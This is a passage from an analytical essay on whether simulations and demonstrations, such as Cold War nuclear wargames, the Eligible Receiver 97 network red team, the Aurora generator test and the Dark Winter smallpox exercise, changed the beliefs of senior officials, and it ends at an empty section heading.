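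Reagan visited the Situation Room on the first day and saw a preview of the attack. Reed recalled a map on which much of the United States "turned into a sea of red". In his 2004 memoir, Reed wrote that the president watched in stunned disbelief, and he had no doubt that Reagan now understood what a Soviet attack would be like.

The Archive is much more cautious, concluding that what Reagan thought about the briefing and the exercise "remains unknown". In his diary for that day, he mentioned only working on speeches for a trip. On 5 March he telephoned the players from his ranch and told them that he prayed they would never have to use the procedures they had tested, and that the nation was better off for the test. Any president might have said this, so the call reveals little about what he thought of the exercise.

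Reed was in the room, and a map like that would shake most people. But he had managed the briefings, wrote about them twenty-two years later, and was inferring Reagan's state of mind. His recollection of the briefings themselves is a bit more useful because he cites Reagan's questions, from which he judged that the president was working to understand the consequences of a nuclear exchange.

Reagan's diary does not mention the exercise, but this is only weak evidence on the other side. He may have left it out because it was secret, although he did write about a nuclear war briefing the following year.

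The lessons that officials below him drew from Ivy League are easier to show. Fred Iklé, the under secretary of defense for policy, concluded that the government should prepare in advance to use the hotline to Moscow, which had failed during the exercise. A CIA executive noted that the staff had inundated the exercise president with intelligence reports. Another CIA official complained that the companion exercise mixed realistic and implausible play. With Soviet bombers three hours away, staff at the command post had become preoccupied with how to reconstitute Congress. That official also reported that Richard Schweiker, the health secretary and a possible successor to the president, had trouble following the briefing on the war plan.

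These lessons were about procedure, and officials wrote them down within weeks. In September 1982 Reagan signed a directive on keeping the national leadership functioning during a nuclear war, which included the idea of dispersing and hiding his possible successors. The exercises had tested that idea, although the Carter administration had begun testing it earlier.

### Other reasons for Reagan's turn

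Reagan disliked nuclear weapons long before he saw simulated wars on maps, so those wars may not explain why his policy towards the Soviet Union moved from confrontation to negotiation between 1983 and 1985. The Archive describes deep feelings that he had held for years, including a wish to abolish the weapons and a particular hostility to having to decide on their use in a crisis. Before he became president, his advisers wondered whether he would retaliate at all if warned of incoming missiles. The Archive considers it possible that the exercise strengthened these feelings.

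Reagan had also begun to talk to the Soviets before Proud Prophet. In February 1983 his secretary of state, George Shultz, brought the Soviet ambassador to the White House for a long private conversation with him. A television film and a NATO exercise that autumn are rival explanations for his change of course.

*The Day After* is a drama about a nuclear attack on the area around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan watched a tape of it at Camp David on 10 October 1983, before ABC broadcast it on 20 November to an audience of about 100 million. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed". This is better evidence of a reaction than anything that survives from Ivy League, because it is dated, immediate and in his own words. However, the entry is evidence more of his feelings than of any new belief. He also wrote that the country had to do all it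 could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, but he had held both views for years.

In an entry for 18 November, Reagan described a "most sobering" briefing by Weinberger and Vessey on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack. This is the closest thing to a link between the players of Proud Prophet and the president. The two men had fought a simulated nuclear war five months earlier, and it probably had some effect on how they talked about the real plan, but Reagan doesn't mention a game in the entry. In his memoir he compared the briefing with the film and recalled that some people at the Pentagon still thought a nuclear war was winnable. If he remembered correctly, Proud Prophet had not convinced everyone there otherwise.

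The NATO exercise was Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise in November 1983 that practised the change from conventional to nuclear war and ended a much larger series of autumn manoeuvres. According to a well-known story, Soviet leaders feared that it was cover for a real first strike, and the world came close to nuclear war. Much of this story comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, who reported an alarming telegram from Moscow. American intelligence also saw some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland go on alert. In 1990 a board of presidential advisers on intelligence took the danger seriously and criticised earlier assessments for understating it.

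Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, argues that the scare was far less grave than that. He uses sources from the Warsaw Pact, the side that was supposedly afraid. East German military intelligence knew the exercise's script beforehand and reported that the nuclear phase reflected the aims of the exercise, not NATO's view of the real situation. The Czechoslovak report gave Able Archer barely more than a page. A general on the Soviet staff recalled that his side listened to NATO's nuclear release communications every hour and expected to recognise a real order. Several other Soviet commanders denied in interviews that anyone had thought an attack was likely.

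Miles also cites a 1984 American intelligence estimate, according to which Moscow had raised the readiness of only selected air units. A government that expected a nuclear attack would have alerted many more forces. The National Security Archive, which has long taken the war scare more seriously, published an interview in which the Soviet marshal Sergei Akhromeyev said he did not remember Able Archer but had considered the larger autumn manoeuvres NATO's most dangerous exercises. Weinberger, interviewed for the same history, conceded that the line between a realistic exercise and preparations for an attack is "sometimes quite blurred".

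Miles makes the stronger case about how close the world came to war, mainly because he relies on records made by the people who were supposedly frightened. Interviews with old generals are less reliable, since few soldiers would want to admit that they had nearly panicked over an exercise. The generals may also not have fully known what the political leaders feared.

But Able Archer could have influenced Reagan whether or not the Soviets were really frightened, so long as he thought they were. The evidence about what he thought is conflicting. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser at the time, said in 1988 that Reagan had discounted the reports. According to McFarlane, Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid to influence him, and that he should ignore them in either case. Yet in his diary on 18 November 1983, Reagan called the Soviets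 "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He wrote in his memoir that three years in office had taught him, to his surprise, that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America.

That is as clear a statement of changed belief as any in this history, but Reagan attributed the change to three years of experience, not to an exercise. The belief was also about Soviet fears, whereas Ivy League and Proud Prophet were mostly about what would happen once a war had started. Even with changed beliefs, Reagan could not have got very far without a willing partner, and by 1985 he had one in Mikhail Gorbachev.

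### Schelling's Berlin games

Schelling had already run a crisis game for people close to a president. The players in his Berlin games, which began at Camp David in September 1961, included McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser; Carl Kaysen, Bundy's deputy; and John McNaughton, a Pentagon official. War Room says that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, opposed a superpower crisis exercise that Schelling wanted to run in those years. The Berlin games went ahead, so Schelling presumably had in mind something grander, with cabinet members playing.

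Schelling's games had nearly the opposite result from Proud Prophet. The control team kept adding provocations, but the players found ways to avoid a major war. Alan Ferguson, who helped run the games, remembered above all how hard it was to start a fight.

The same man directed the control team in 1961 and in 1983, so the difference probably lies in the situations he gave the players. In the Berlin games, officials improvised over access to a city and could always choose a smaller move. In Proud Prophet, they were losing a war in Germany and had a doctrine to follow. Taken together, the games suggest that leaders will be very reluctant to start a nuclear exchange and will find it very hard to stop one. An official who had played only one of the games could easily have learned only one of these lessons.

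A year after the Berlin games, several of the players were involved in the Cuban missile crisis. Schelling liked to repeat an exchange between two of them at the time. One said the crisis showed how realistic Schelling's games were, and the other replied that the games showed how unrealistic the crisis was. The exchange is decent evidence that they remembered the games under pressure, although the story comes from Schelling, who organised them. It isn't evidence of which beliefs, if any, either man had given up.

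The conduct of Bundy, Kaysen and McNaughton during the Cuban missile crisis doesn't settle whether playing changed their beliefs. Only Bundy was a regular member of the small committee that advised Kennedy, and on 19 October 1962 he argued for an air strike on Cuba. Kaysen spent much of the crisis on other business, including a war between India and China. Kennedy and McNamara, who had not played, had more to do with the cautious outcome.

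### Whose beliefs changed

Weinberger is the leader whose beliefs most likely changed. Two people who worked on Proud Prophet say that it affected him, and the course of the game gave him good reason to doubt that NATO's doctrine could control a nuclear war. The evidence best supports the view that he became more certain of something he had already heard from Schelling and perhaps half accepted. His later insistence on better limited nuclear options suggests that he didn't give up on them. There is even less evidence about Vessey.

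The evidence that Ivy League changed Reagan's beliefs is weaker. The exercise may have made a danger he already hated more vivid to him, but the only witness to his reaction is the aide who arranged for him to see it. There is better evidence that the film affected him. For the Berlin games, the evidence suggests only that the players remembered the experience when they needed it, which is closer to a change in attention than a change in belief.

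The missing pages of the Proud Prophet report might make this clearer, particularly if they include what Weinberger and Vessey said at the end. A note by either man from before June 1983 about what he expected a limited nuclear strike to achieve would be even more useful.

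## Red teams that broke into real networks

A government can test the security of its computer networks by attacking them itself, without killing anybody. An official who doubts that hackers could get into a military command centre can have a red team try, rather than rely on an umpire's opinion. Caspar Weinberger had no comparably safe way to test his beliefs about nuclear war.

If the team gets in, it has produced an existence proof, meaning it has shown that something can be done by doing it. A scenario cannot do this, because it starts from the assumption that the attack works and covers only what would follow. When an AI system finds and exploits a real software flaw while officials watch, that is also an existence proof.

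Bayes' rule shows roughly how much such a demonstration can change beliefs. Suppose the official puts a 10% probability on the claim that outsiders could break into the command centre. If the claim is true, she thinks a good red team would have a 90% chance of breaking in within a fortnight. If it is false, she would see a successful break-in only if somebody had rigged the test, and she gives that a 0.1% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 900, and a successful break-in moves her odds from 1:9 to 100:1, a probability of about 99%. An umpired wargame could hardly move her that far. But if she put the chance of a rigged test at 10%, because an insider might have helped, the ratio would be only 9 and her probability would rise to 50%. The demonstration's effect therefore depends heavily on the rules of the test and on whether she can inspect the results.

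Also, a successful break-in proves only that a particular team, using particular tools, got into one network on one occasion, and any broader conclusion is an inference.

### Eligible Receiver 97

Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), wanted to attack the Pentagon's networks because warnings about their security had failed. He had commanded the Air Force Information Warfare Center in Texas, whose staff kept detecting intruders in military computers and had found ways to counter them. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, few senior officers took notice or cared. Minihan had also heard that in small exercises against single battalions or air wings, the hackers always won. He proposed having hackers attack the whole Defense Department in the next Eligible Receiver, a regular exercise that the Joint Staff ran without notice.

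It took him a year to get permission, largely because the Pentagon's general counsel needed convincing that the NSA could legally hack into military computers. The lawyers' one restriction was that the red team use only hardware and software that anyone could obtain, not the agency's secret equipment. This made the result more persuasive, because a sceptical general could not reply that no enemy had the red team's tools.

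In the scenario, hackers working for North Korea and Iran tried to force the United States to lift sanctions. They attacked the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities and the Hawaiian island of Oahu in a tabletop exercise, which drew on recent studies of how easy such an attack might be. The exercise also included a real attack on the military's telephones, fax machines and computers, first at Pacific Command and then at the Pentagon and elsewhere. The public did not know that there was also some live role-play until *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) described newly declassified documents. People playing North Korean special forces hijacked a ship at sea, and the script had attackers holding hostages at a satellite tracking station.

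The exercise began on 9 June 1997, after months of quiet reconnaissance. The organisers had set aside two weeks, but by Kaplan's account the team penetrated the entire defence network in four days. On the first day it got into the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's orders in a war. Little of this required exceptional skill, because many computers had no password or an obvious one, and some officers gave theirs to strangers over the telephone. In most systems the team only left a marker to prove it had been there, but in others it altered messages, deleted files and shut down telephone lines. One officer, who did not know this was an exercise, wrote to his commander, "I don't trust my command-control."

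"The entire network" may be a little too strong. John Campbell, an Air Force general who worked on the exercise's lessons, remembered reconnaissance of unclassified and some classified networks, and about ten days of play. But the participants agree that the defenders did badly. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said in the official after-action video that the team had used only about 30% of what it could have. Kaplan writes that only one person in the department responded effectively, a technical officer in a Marine unit who noticed something odd and took his server offline.

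### The deputy secretary's conversion

The exercise most clearly changed the mind of John Hamre, who became deputy secretary of defense at the end of July 1997. As the Pentagon's comptroller, he had tried to cut the NSA's budget. When Minihan briefed him on information warfare a few weeks before the exercise, Hamre sighed and said, "Ken, you're giving me a headache."

After Hamre took office, Campbell summarised the red team's results for him, and the team's leader, Captain Michael Sare, presented photographs of discarded password lists and recordings of officers reading their passwords aloud. Records like these make it much harder to believe that somebody rigged the test. Hamre asked who was in charge of fixing the problem, but nobody was.

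*Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012), the Atlantic Council's transcript of a discussion among early cyber commanders, records Campbell and another general, James Bryan, both recalling that they heard Hamre ask this. Bryan had been sent along to take notes for the Army. Campbell wrongly credited Hamre with authorising the exercise, which took place before Hamre had the job, but his account of the question matches Bryan's.

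Hamre's case is better evidence of changed belief than Weinberger's. His earlier attitude, the approximate date of the change and his later conduct are all consistent with the exercise having changed his mind. That conduct also took some effort, because he backed a new cyber command against the wishes of the armed services. The main weakness is that his promotion might explain the change instead. As comptroller he looked for things to cut, but as deputy secretary he was responsible for the networks, so he might have become more interested anyway. Another weakness is that the headache remark comes from a book published almost twenty years later.

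Other senior people soon learned of the results. Joint Staff slides in the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* list briefings by 2 July for senior commanders, a presidential commission on infrastructure and the armed services. The defense secretary's briefing was due the next day. Technicians were still restoring the systems at the time.

Some of the lessons went further than the evidence. *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015) quotes a Pentagon spokesman who said the department had learned that hackers could have a dramatic impact on national infrastructure, including the power grid. But no one had attacked the grid. The planners had assumed that such an attack would work, and the real break-ins elsewhere probably made that assumption seem better supported than it was.

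The exercise also revealed little about what a hostile government might want to do with its access. Major General Michael Byron complained in *Observation Report* that when his policy planners tried to explain the implications of a larger strategic attack, others dismissed the subject as irrelevant. Only four of his officers had much involvement. He also found it hard to tell a series of crimes from a concerted attack on the country, a distinction that determines whether the police or the military should respond.

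### Solar Sunrise and the joint task force

In February 1998, eight months after the exercise, intruders got into at least eleven of the Pentagon's unclassified systems while the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf for a possible conflict with Iraq. Investigators traced some of the activity to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq, and wondered whether Iraq was responsible (National Security Archive, 2023). Hamre called it the "most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had yet seen. After three weeks, investigators found that the intruders were two teenagers in California, guided by an older teenager in Israel. The case became known as Solar Sunrise.

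Solar Sunrise showed that teenagers had the skill and the inclination to break into military networks. The exercise had left room for doubt because its red team, though limited to ordinary tools, was made up of NSA hackers, and a doubter could reasonably ask whether anyone else could and would do the same. (Kaplan reports that the red team had also run into real intruders, apparently from France, but only a handful of officials heard about them.) The teenagers reached no classified systems, so Solar Sunrise alone would have been much weaker evidence that an enemy could disrupt military command. But the systems they did reach held logistics and administrative data that the military needed to deploy its forces.

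In December 1998 the Pentagon created the Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense, under Campbell's command, to direct the response to attacks across the department. The announcement attributed the need for the task force to both "defense exercises and real world events" (Federation of American Scientists, 1998). Campbell said that the unit grew out of Eligible Receiver and that Solar Sunrise reinforced awareness (Route Fifty, *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic*, 1999). He said much the same in 2012, adding that the staff work had already begun when the teenagers struck. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998), a Pentagon news story from March 1998, instead called the February intrusions the wake-up call.

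Campbell's version seems about right, although he had a stake in the exercise. Both the question of who was in charge and Hamre's interest in it date from 1997. Solar Sunrise then made the question urgent, and a 1999 presentation to the Joint Chiefs listed the same failings for both episodes, including poor warning, unresolved legal issues and weak organisation. The intrusions would probably have led to some reform even without the exercise, because they would have exposed the same confusion, but that reform might well have come later and involved the police more than the military. The armed services might have resisted reform for longer if the intrusions hadn't followed the exercise.

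Some of the ideas were older than either event. The Air Force had proposed an information warfare unit in 1994, and that unit tested a graded alert system for networks in a February 1996 exercise. Eligible Receiver only sped up wider adoption of such a system.

The armed services did resist to some extent. According to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force* (2019), the Navy opposed giving the task force automatic authority over the systems of units under attack, and it objected to Air Force officers filling both top posts. Campbell said that none of the services liked giving up control of their networks, and he had to settle for a weaker form of command than he wanted. The task force was also small, with 23 posts at the start and about thirty people when Bryan took it over in 2000.

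Bryan had also seen the lesson spread unevenly. Soon after the exercise he went to Pacific Command, which he said "had just gotten hammered" by the red team. Its commander admitted knowing nothing about the subject but thought it seemed important. But its operations directorate was "completely disinterested", and Bryan had to set up a network operations centre in his own communications section.

US Cyber Command took shape only in 2010, after several reorganisations and many real attacks, although Campbell had expected a permanent organisation to absorb his task force within two or three years. Martelle therefore gives the exercise too much credit in writing that it led directly to what became Cyber Command.

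### "Back to sleep"

Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, doubted that the wake-up call had a lasting effect. He told Sobczak that people can hear a loud alarm and still go "back to sleep after a while". Lin remembered a flurry of activity before the Pentagon became absorbed in other priorities and two conventional wars. He thought that how much it prioritized cyber security had risen and fallen with the news.

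This claim is more about attention than belief. An officer can remain certain that hackers could get into his network and still spend the year on something else. Incentives also favored other work. *What Is a Cyber Warrior* (2021) describes how the people who fix weaknesses in military networks have struggled to gain the status of warfighters. Their headquarters even describes its mission as "Fight the DODIN", where DODIN is the acronym for the network it maintains.

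Lin also said that when hackers win too easily in a large military exercise, the organisers often restart it with restrictions on the red team. He considered this reasonable, since the other participants still have to train. But readers of the after-action report may never learn that the hackers could have stopped the whole exercise. The organisers of Millennium Challenge similarly restarted the exercise and restricted the red team after it sank the fleet.

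Solar Sunrise is little remembered now, too. The National Security Archive's *SOLAR SUNRISE After 25 Years* (2026) reports that a search of official websites found only a couple of dozen items that mentioned the incident, mostly in passing.

Lin's description fits the Pentagon's habits better than its organisation. The task force survived and grew, and Bryan believed it kept the Code Red worm of 2001 from devastating the department's networks. Richard Andres of the National War College told Sobczak that the government had become much better at deciding which agency should respond to an attack.

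A scholar outside the military made a different criticism, calling Eligible Receiver "a myth that functions even without proof". Hamre had seen Sare's photographs and heard the recordings, but the public had only the word of officials, some of whom wanted bigger budgets. Sare and Abernethy spent years pressing for the release of the documents, and even Sare was surprised that so much was still secret after two decades.

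### The Aurora generator test

The 1997 exercise assumed that hackers could do serious damage to the power supply. In March 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory tested part of that assumption by attacking a diesel generator through its control system. The test, code-named Aurora, proved that a remote computer attack could physically wreck a generator. ASIS International's *Slow Going in Utility Cybersecurity* (2009) describes a video of the machine smoking and seizing up, which somebody leaked to the media later that year.

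The government kept the technical details restricted. On 21 June 2007 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the industry, issued an advisory with recommended protections. Compliance was voluntary, and NERC did not yet have a contact list for all 1,800 companies concerned. In a follow-up survey, NERC asked only whether each company's protective work was complete, in progress or not being done.

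Officials disagreed about how well the response had gone. At a hearing in October 2007, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *To Secure the Electric Grid* (2009), a senior Homeland Security official called the response a "great example of collaboration". James Langevin, who chaired the hearing, believed companies had not fully carried out the protections and asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to investigate.

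FERC planned to require detailed reports, but the companies worried about confidentiality, so FERC staff settled for voluntary interviews. By May 2008 they had interviewed more than 20 utilities, usually for six to eight hours each. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resilience and Security* (2008) reports that none of the companies had ignored the advisory, but they had interpreted the threat in very different ways, and all wanted more information about the attack and how to prevent it. Langevin doubted that anyone could find a "more disorganized, ineffective response" to a national security issue of such importance.

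Secrecy was part of the problem. The government had good reasons to keep the method from attackers, but without knowing the method, an engineer who watched the video of hackers destroying a generator could not easily tell whether they could destroy hers.

Another obstacle was that FERC could not write standards itself, and the industry's own process could take years. Its chairman asked Congress for authority to issue emergency rules when a national security agency identified a threat. Joseph McClelland (2009), the head of its reliability office, told Congress that existing law excluded virtually all grid facilities in some large cities, including New York. FERC approved eight mandatory cyber security standards in January 2008, but NERC had submitted them in August 2006, so the Aurora test cannot have prompted them. NERC took more than three years to go from advising companies about Aurora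 to requiring protections, according to SC Magazine's *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw*.

### A simulated blackout for the Senate

On 7 March 2012 the White House tried to persuade senators to give the government the regulatory power it lacked. In a closed room in the Capitol, senior officials simulated a cyberattack on New York City's power supply during a summer heat wave. The presenters included the homeland security secretary and the directors of the FBI and the NSA. All 100 senators were invited, and a Senate aide estimated that 25 to 30 came, according to The Hill's *White House simulates cyberattack for senators in push for more regulation*.

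The exercise was meant to make senators appreciate the need for new legal powers. The administration supported a bill, sponsored by Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins, that would have the Department of Homeland Security set security standards for companies running critical infrastructure. Because the exercise was a scenario, it could not prove that anyone was able to black out New York.

Collins called the simulation "very compelling" afterwards. Jay Rockefeller, another supporter of the bill, thought it had convinced several colleagues that they had to act at once, though he did not name them. In Bangor Daily News' *Mock cyber attack on New York used by administration* (2012), Roy Blunt, a Republican, called it helpful because it "got a whole bunch of senators thinking about the same thing", but said it had not swayed him towards either of the competing bills. Kay Bailey Hutchison, who had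 sponsored the Republican alternative, immediately resumed criticising the "big new bureaucracy" in the administration's bill.

The sponsors later made the standards voluntary, but the US Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill. On 2 August the Senate voted 52 to 46 to end debate, eight votes short of the 60 required. Rosenzweig (2012) noted that day in *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* that the NSA's director and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had both written in support of the bill.

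Senators on both sides already accepted that the danger was real. On the day of the vote, Blunt told the Senate that he and three colleagues had spent the year bringing senators together to discuss it (Congressional Record, *Cyber Security*, 2012). The Senate had also held dozens of hearings on the subject. After all this, one more evening, however gripping, was unlikely to add much.

They disagreed about regulation. John McCain, who led the opposition, objected that the bill would let unelected officials impose rules on American businesses and hold back job creation. His alternative would have encouraged companies to share information about threats and given them some legal protection for doing so. *What Happened to the Cybersecurity Bill* (Baker, 2012) estimates that the administration, the leading senators on both sides and a bipartisan majority of the House had all endorsed about two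 thirds of the bill's basic ideas. Baker blamed the bill's failure partly on the Chamber, which had threatened to lower its ratings of senators who voted for it, and partly on privacy groups, which had made even information sharing controversial. He also criticised McCain for failing to deliver a compromise and the White House for threatening to veto a narrower House bill. These obstacles had little to do with whether hackers could cut off New York's electricity.

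A more dramatic demonstration probably wouldn't have changed the result, because even real attacks didn't change it. Two weeks after the vote, a virus wiped 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and in September attackers disrupted the websites of several large American banks. Lieberman cited both attacks in a speech that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published in *Senate Rejects Second Chance to Safeguard Most Critical Cyber Networks*. The Senate voted again in November, and the bill failed with 51 votes.

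The simulation may still have persuaded a few undecided senators who would otherwise have voted no. Nobody published a count of the senators' intentions before and after it, so we can't rule this out.

### What a break-in leaves open

Even perfect proof that a break-in was possible would have left the senators much to argue about. The expected loss from a cyberattack in a given year is roughly the chance that somebody attempts one, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds and by the damage it would do. A successful break-in shows that the chance of success is above zero, and a series of them gives some idea of how high it is. The chance of an attempt and the damage it would do have to be estimated from other evidence.

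Suppose two senators have watched the same break-in and agree that a serious attempt on the grid would succeed half the time. They also agree that a successful attempt would cost $10 billion, the upper estimate for the North American blackout of 2003. The first senator thinks there is a one in ten chance of an attempt each year, so she expects an average loss of $500 million a year. The second thinks the chance is one in a thousand, so he expects $5 million. A security programme that prevented every such loss for $100 million a year would be worth the money by her estimate but not by his. They might disagree about the damage as well. The 2003 blackout lasted up to four days, but a security consultant told reporters after the Senate simulation that hackers could cause blackouts of nine to 18 months.

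A break-in also can't settle who should pay for better security. Hamre was responsible for an organisation that owned the vulnerable networks, and his first remedy needed only a couple of dozen people. But Lieberman estimated that private companies owned 80 to 85% of the nation's critical infrastructure. A senator could believe the whole New York scenario and still think that the companies should decide how much to spend on protection, or that taxpayers should contribute. To help with that choice, the White House would have needed to show how much risk the proposed standards would remove and what they would cost.

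## Dark Winter and smallpox vaccination

John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense whose mind Eligible Receiver had changed, later conceived an exercise called Dark Winter. By 2001 he was running the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and he wanted former officials to face a simulated biological attack on the United States. The exercise had to rely on a scenario because a red team could not release smallpox to see how far it would spread.

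Dark Winter took place at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. Within eighteen months the government had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American and had begun vaccinating soldiers. But the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came in between, and they are strong alternative explanations for these decisions.

### Three meetings about smallpox

The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the organisers' account, names four principal designers. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby worked at a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, and Mark DeMier and Randy Larsen worked at ANSER, a research institute. A terrorism-prevention institute in Oklahoma City paid for the exercise.

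Most of the players were former senior officials. Sam Nunn, who had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, played the president. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, and William Sessions, a former FBI director, played their old roles, and Frank Keating, the serving governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Five journalists questioned the president at a press conference during the exercise.

The exercise consisted of three mock meetings of the National Security Council. *Dark Winter* (2001), the script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, sets the first meeting on 9 December 2002. The council has gathered to discuss Iraqi troops near the Kuwaiti border when it learns of smallpox in Oklahoma City. Laboratories have confirmed 20 cases, and doctors suspect 30 more in Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. The country has 12 million doses of vaccine for about 280 million people.

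Advisers offered three ways to use the vaccine. The first, which used the fewest doses, was to vaccinate only patients' contacts and key workers, leaving 8.9 million doses. The other two were to vaccinate everyone in the three affected cities, with or without sending a share of the vaccine to every state at once. *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) reports that the players chose the first option.

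It lasted about two days. At the second meeting, set six days after the first, the players learned that political pressure had forced the government to hand out vaccine much more widely. Only 1.25 million doses remained, and there were 2,000 cases in 15 states. By the third meeting, on 22 December, the vaccine had run out. There were 16,000 cases in 25 states, 1,000 people had died, and new American vaccine was at least four weeks away. The players then saw a projection of three million cases by early February, and the exercise ended.

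Dark Winter's organisers called the tabletop exercise a "senior-level war game", but it had no red team, and the players' main decision did little to slow the epidemic. As the anthropologist Lakoff writes in *Unprepared*, no possible decision could have averted disaster. Some of the speeches were also scripted, including Keating's memorable wish to promise vaccine to all 3.5 million Oklahomans within 72 hours.

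The players' arguments were unscripted. When Texas closed its border with Oklahoma, the council argued about whether the president should take control of the National Guard. A governor objected, and the attorney general replied that "this question got settled at Appomattox", where the Confederate army surrendered in 1865. These exchanges gave some evidence of how experienced officials would argue in such a crisis, but not of how the crisis would unfold.

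### From the air base to the vice-president

The organisers took their results to Congress within weeks. On 23 July 2001 Nunn told a House hearing that the exercise was only a test but that the country's lack of preparation was "a real emergency". Keating found it astonishing that the country had no vaccines ready for an attack that officials thought possible. Hamre warned a committee chairman that the exercise's video was unpleasant and "too real". The chairman said afterwards that he had felt as if he were in a film, and that his staff had told him, when he asked, that the government had not brought the disease under control.

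One of Nunn's remarks suggests that he learned something from the exercise, though he chaired the board of trustees at CSIS and so is not an independent witness. He said that in 24 years on the Armed Services Committee he had seen plans for almost every kind of threat, and that a biological attack fitted none of the existing categories. O'Toole recalled a similar reaction from a former deputy secretary of defense, who felt tentative about his decisions for most of the exercise because the issues were so unfamiliar. Both men were used to being competent in a crisis, and they probably left less sure that their experience would help in this one, although nobody recorded what they had expected beforehand.

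Few people outside the exercise heard about it at first, and most of those who did were not very alarmed, according to Pitt Med, the magazine of the medical school in Pittsburgh that later hired O'Toole and Inglesby. That changed after the 11 September attacks, when Vice-President Dick Cheney watched the videotapes of the exercise and asked for a briefing. O'Toole and others briefed him that month. The organisers also briefed Tom Ridge, who led the new homeland security effort, and senior members of Congress.

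Pitt Med reports that the government ordered new vaccine within a week of Cheney's briefing. If so, the anthrax letters cannot have prompted that order, because doctors did not diagnose the first victim until 4 October. But the article is a friendly profile of the exercise's designers, and the clearest public steps came later. In mid-October the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, said he wanted a dose for every American. On 28 November his department signed a contract for 155 million doses, enough to bring the total close to that goal.

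### The attacks and the exercise

The attacks of 11 September showed that terrorists would try to kill thousands of Americans, and the anthrax letters, which killed five people, showed that somebody would use a biological weapon on American soil. Both were evidence about the chance of an attempted attack, which Dark Winter could not provide because its attack was scripted. The letters also put bioterrorism, which had mostly interested specialists, in the news every day, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* describes.

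The timing suggests that the attacks were necessary for the government to place a large new vaccine order. It placed none in the eleven weeks between the exercise and the attacks, even though the organisers had a video, famous players and a hearing in Congress. Without the attacks, officials might well have set Dark Winter aside, as British and American officials later did with the pandemic exercises Cygnus and Crimson Contagion.

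But nothing in the anthrax attacks pointed to smallpox. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and the obvious response to the letters was to buy antibiotics. Officials newly afraid of biological weapons could have spent the money on many things. Dark Winter presented a specific disease, a vaccine shortage and a video of what that shortage might lead to.

Even so, the exercise was only one of the reasons smallpox came to be seen as the top biological threat. Lakoff describes a 1999 meeting at which government biodefence experts agreed unanimously that smallpox was the main biological threat to prepare for. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate the disease and founded the Hopkins centre, said then that an attack was unlikely but would be "a real catastrophe". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had signed a contract for 40 million new doses before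 the exercise, and the players heard about it in their first briefing. Henderson later became an adviser to the health secretary, so he could have argued for more vaccine without a video of the exercise.

Cheney's case is therefore fairly weak evidence of a changed belief. The timing fits, and his request for a briefing shows interest. But no record of his earlier views on smallpox has come to light, the organisers are the main source for the link between the briefing and the vaccine, and the September 11 attacks are a strong alternative explanation. The exercise most likely gave an already frightened government a reason to spend on smallpox sooner than it otherwise would have, though the evidence doesn't show how much sooner.

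### Who took the vaccine

On 13 December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a smallpox vaccination campaign. About 500,000 military personnel would be ordered to take the vaccine. State health departments and hospitals would offer it to roughly the same number of civilian volunteers, who would treat the first patients in an outbreak. In a second stage, the government planned to offer the vaccine to as many as ten million health workers, police officers and firefighters.

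The military had vaccinated more than 450,000 people by mid-2003. Just under 40,000 civilians volunteered, about 8% of the first-stage target and 0.4% of the ten million.

The campaign followed advice that Nunn had given in July 2001. He had told Congress that nobody could expect unvaccinated emergency workers to expose themselves and their families to smallpox. In the scenario, many frightened hospital staff had stayed at home. Barrett credits the Dark Winter briefings with winning White House support for a national campaign. His only source is SourceWatch, a website that volunteers could edit, so the claim needs better support. The campaign also began three months before the invasion of Iraq, which American officials suspected of holding the virus.

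The volunteers had to weigh that suspicion against a known risk to themselves. According to the Dark Winter briefing, up to 1 in 5,000 people vaccinated would have a serious and possibly fatal reaction. At that rate, vaccinating 500,000 people would cause 100 serious reactions, and ten million would cause 2,000. A nurse could reasonably accept this risk if she thought an attack was likely, but neither the exercise nor the government had given her the probability of one. Several people suffered heart problems after vaccination, Congress did not provide compensation for injuries until April 2003, and American troops found no smallpox in Iraq.

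Leaders had found the scenario frightening enough to buy vaccine, at a small cost for the federal government. Most of the people who would have borne the medical risk declined vaccination. Many of them had presumably never heard of Dark Winter, so their refusal reflects more on the vaccination campaign than on the exercise. But it shows that alarming officials can achieve little when a policy depends on thousands of other people sharing their alarm.

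### How many people each patient infects

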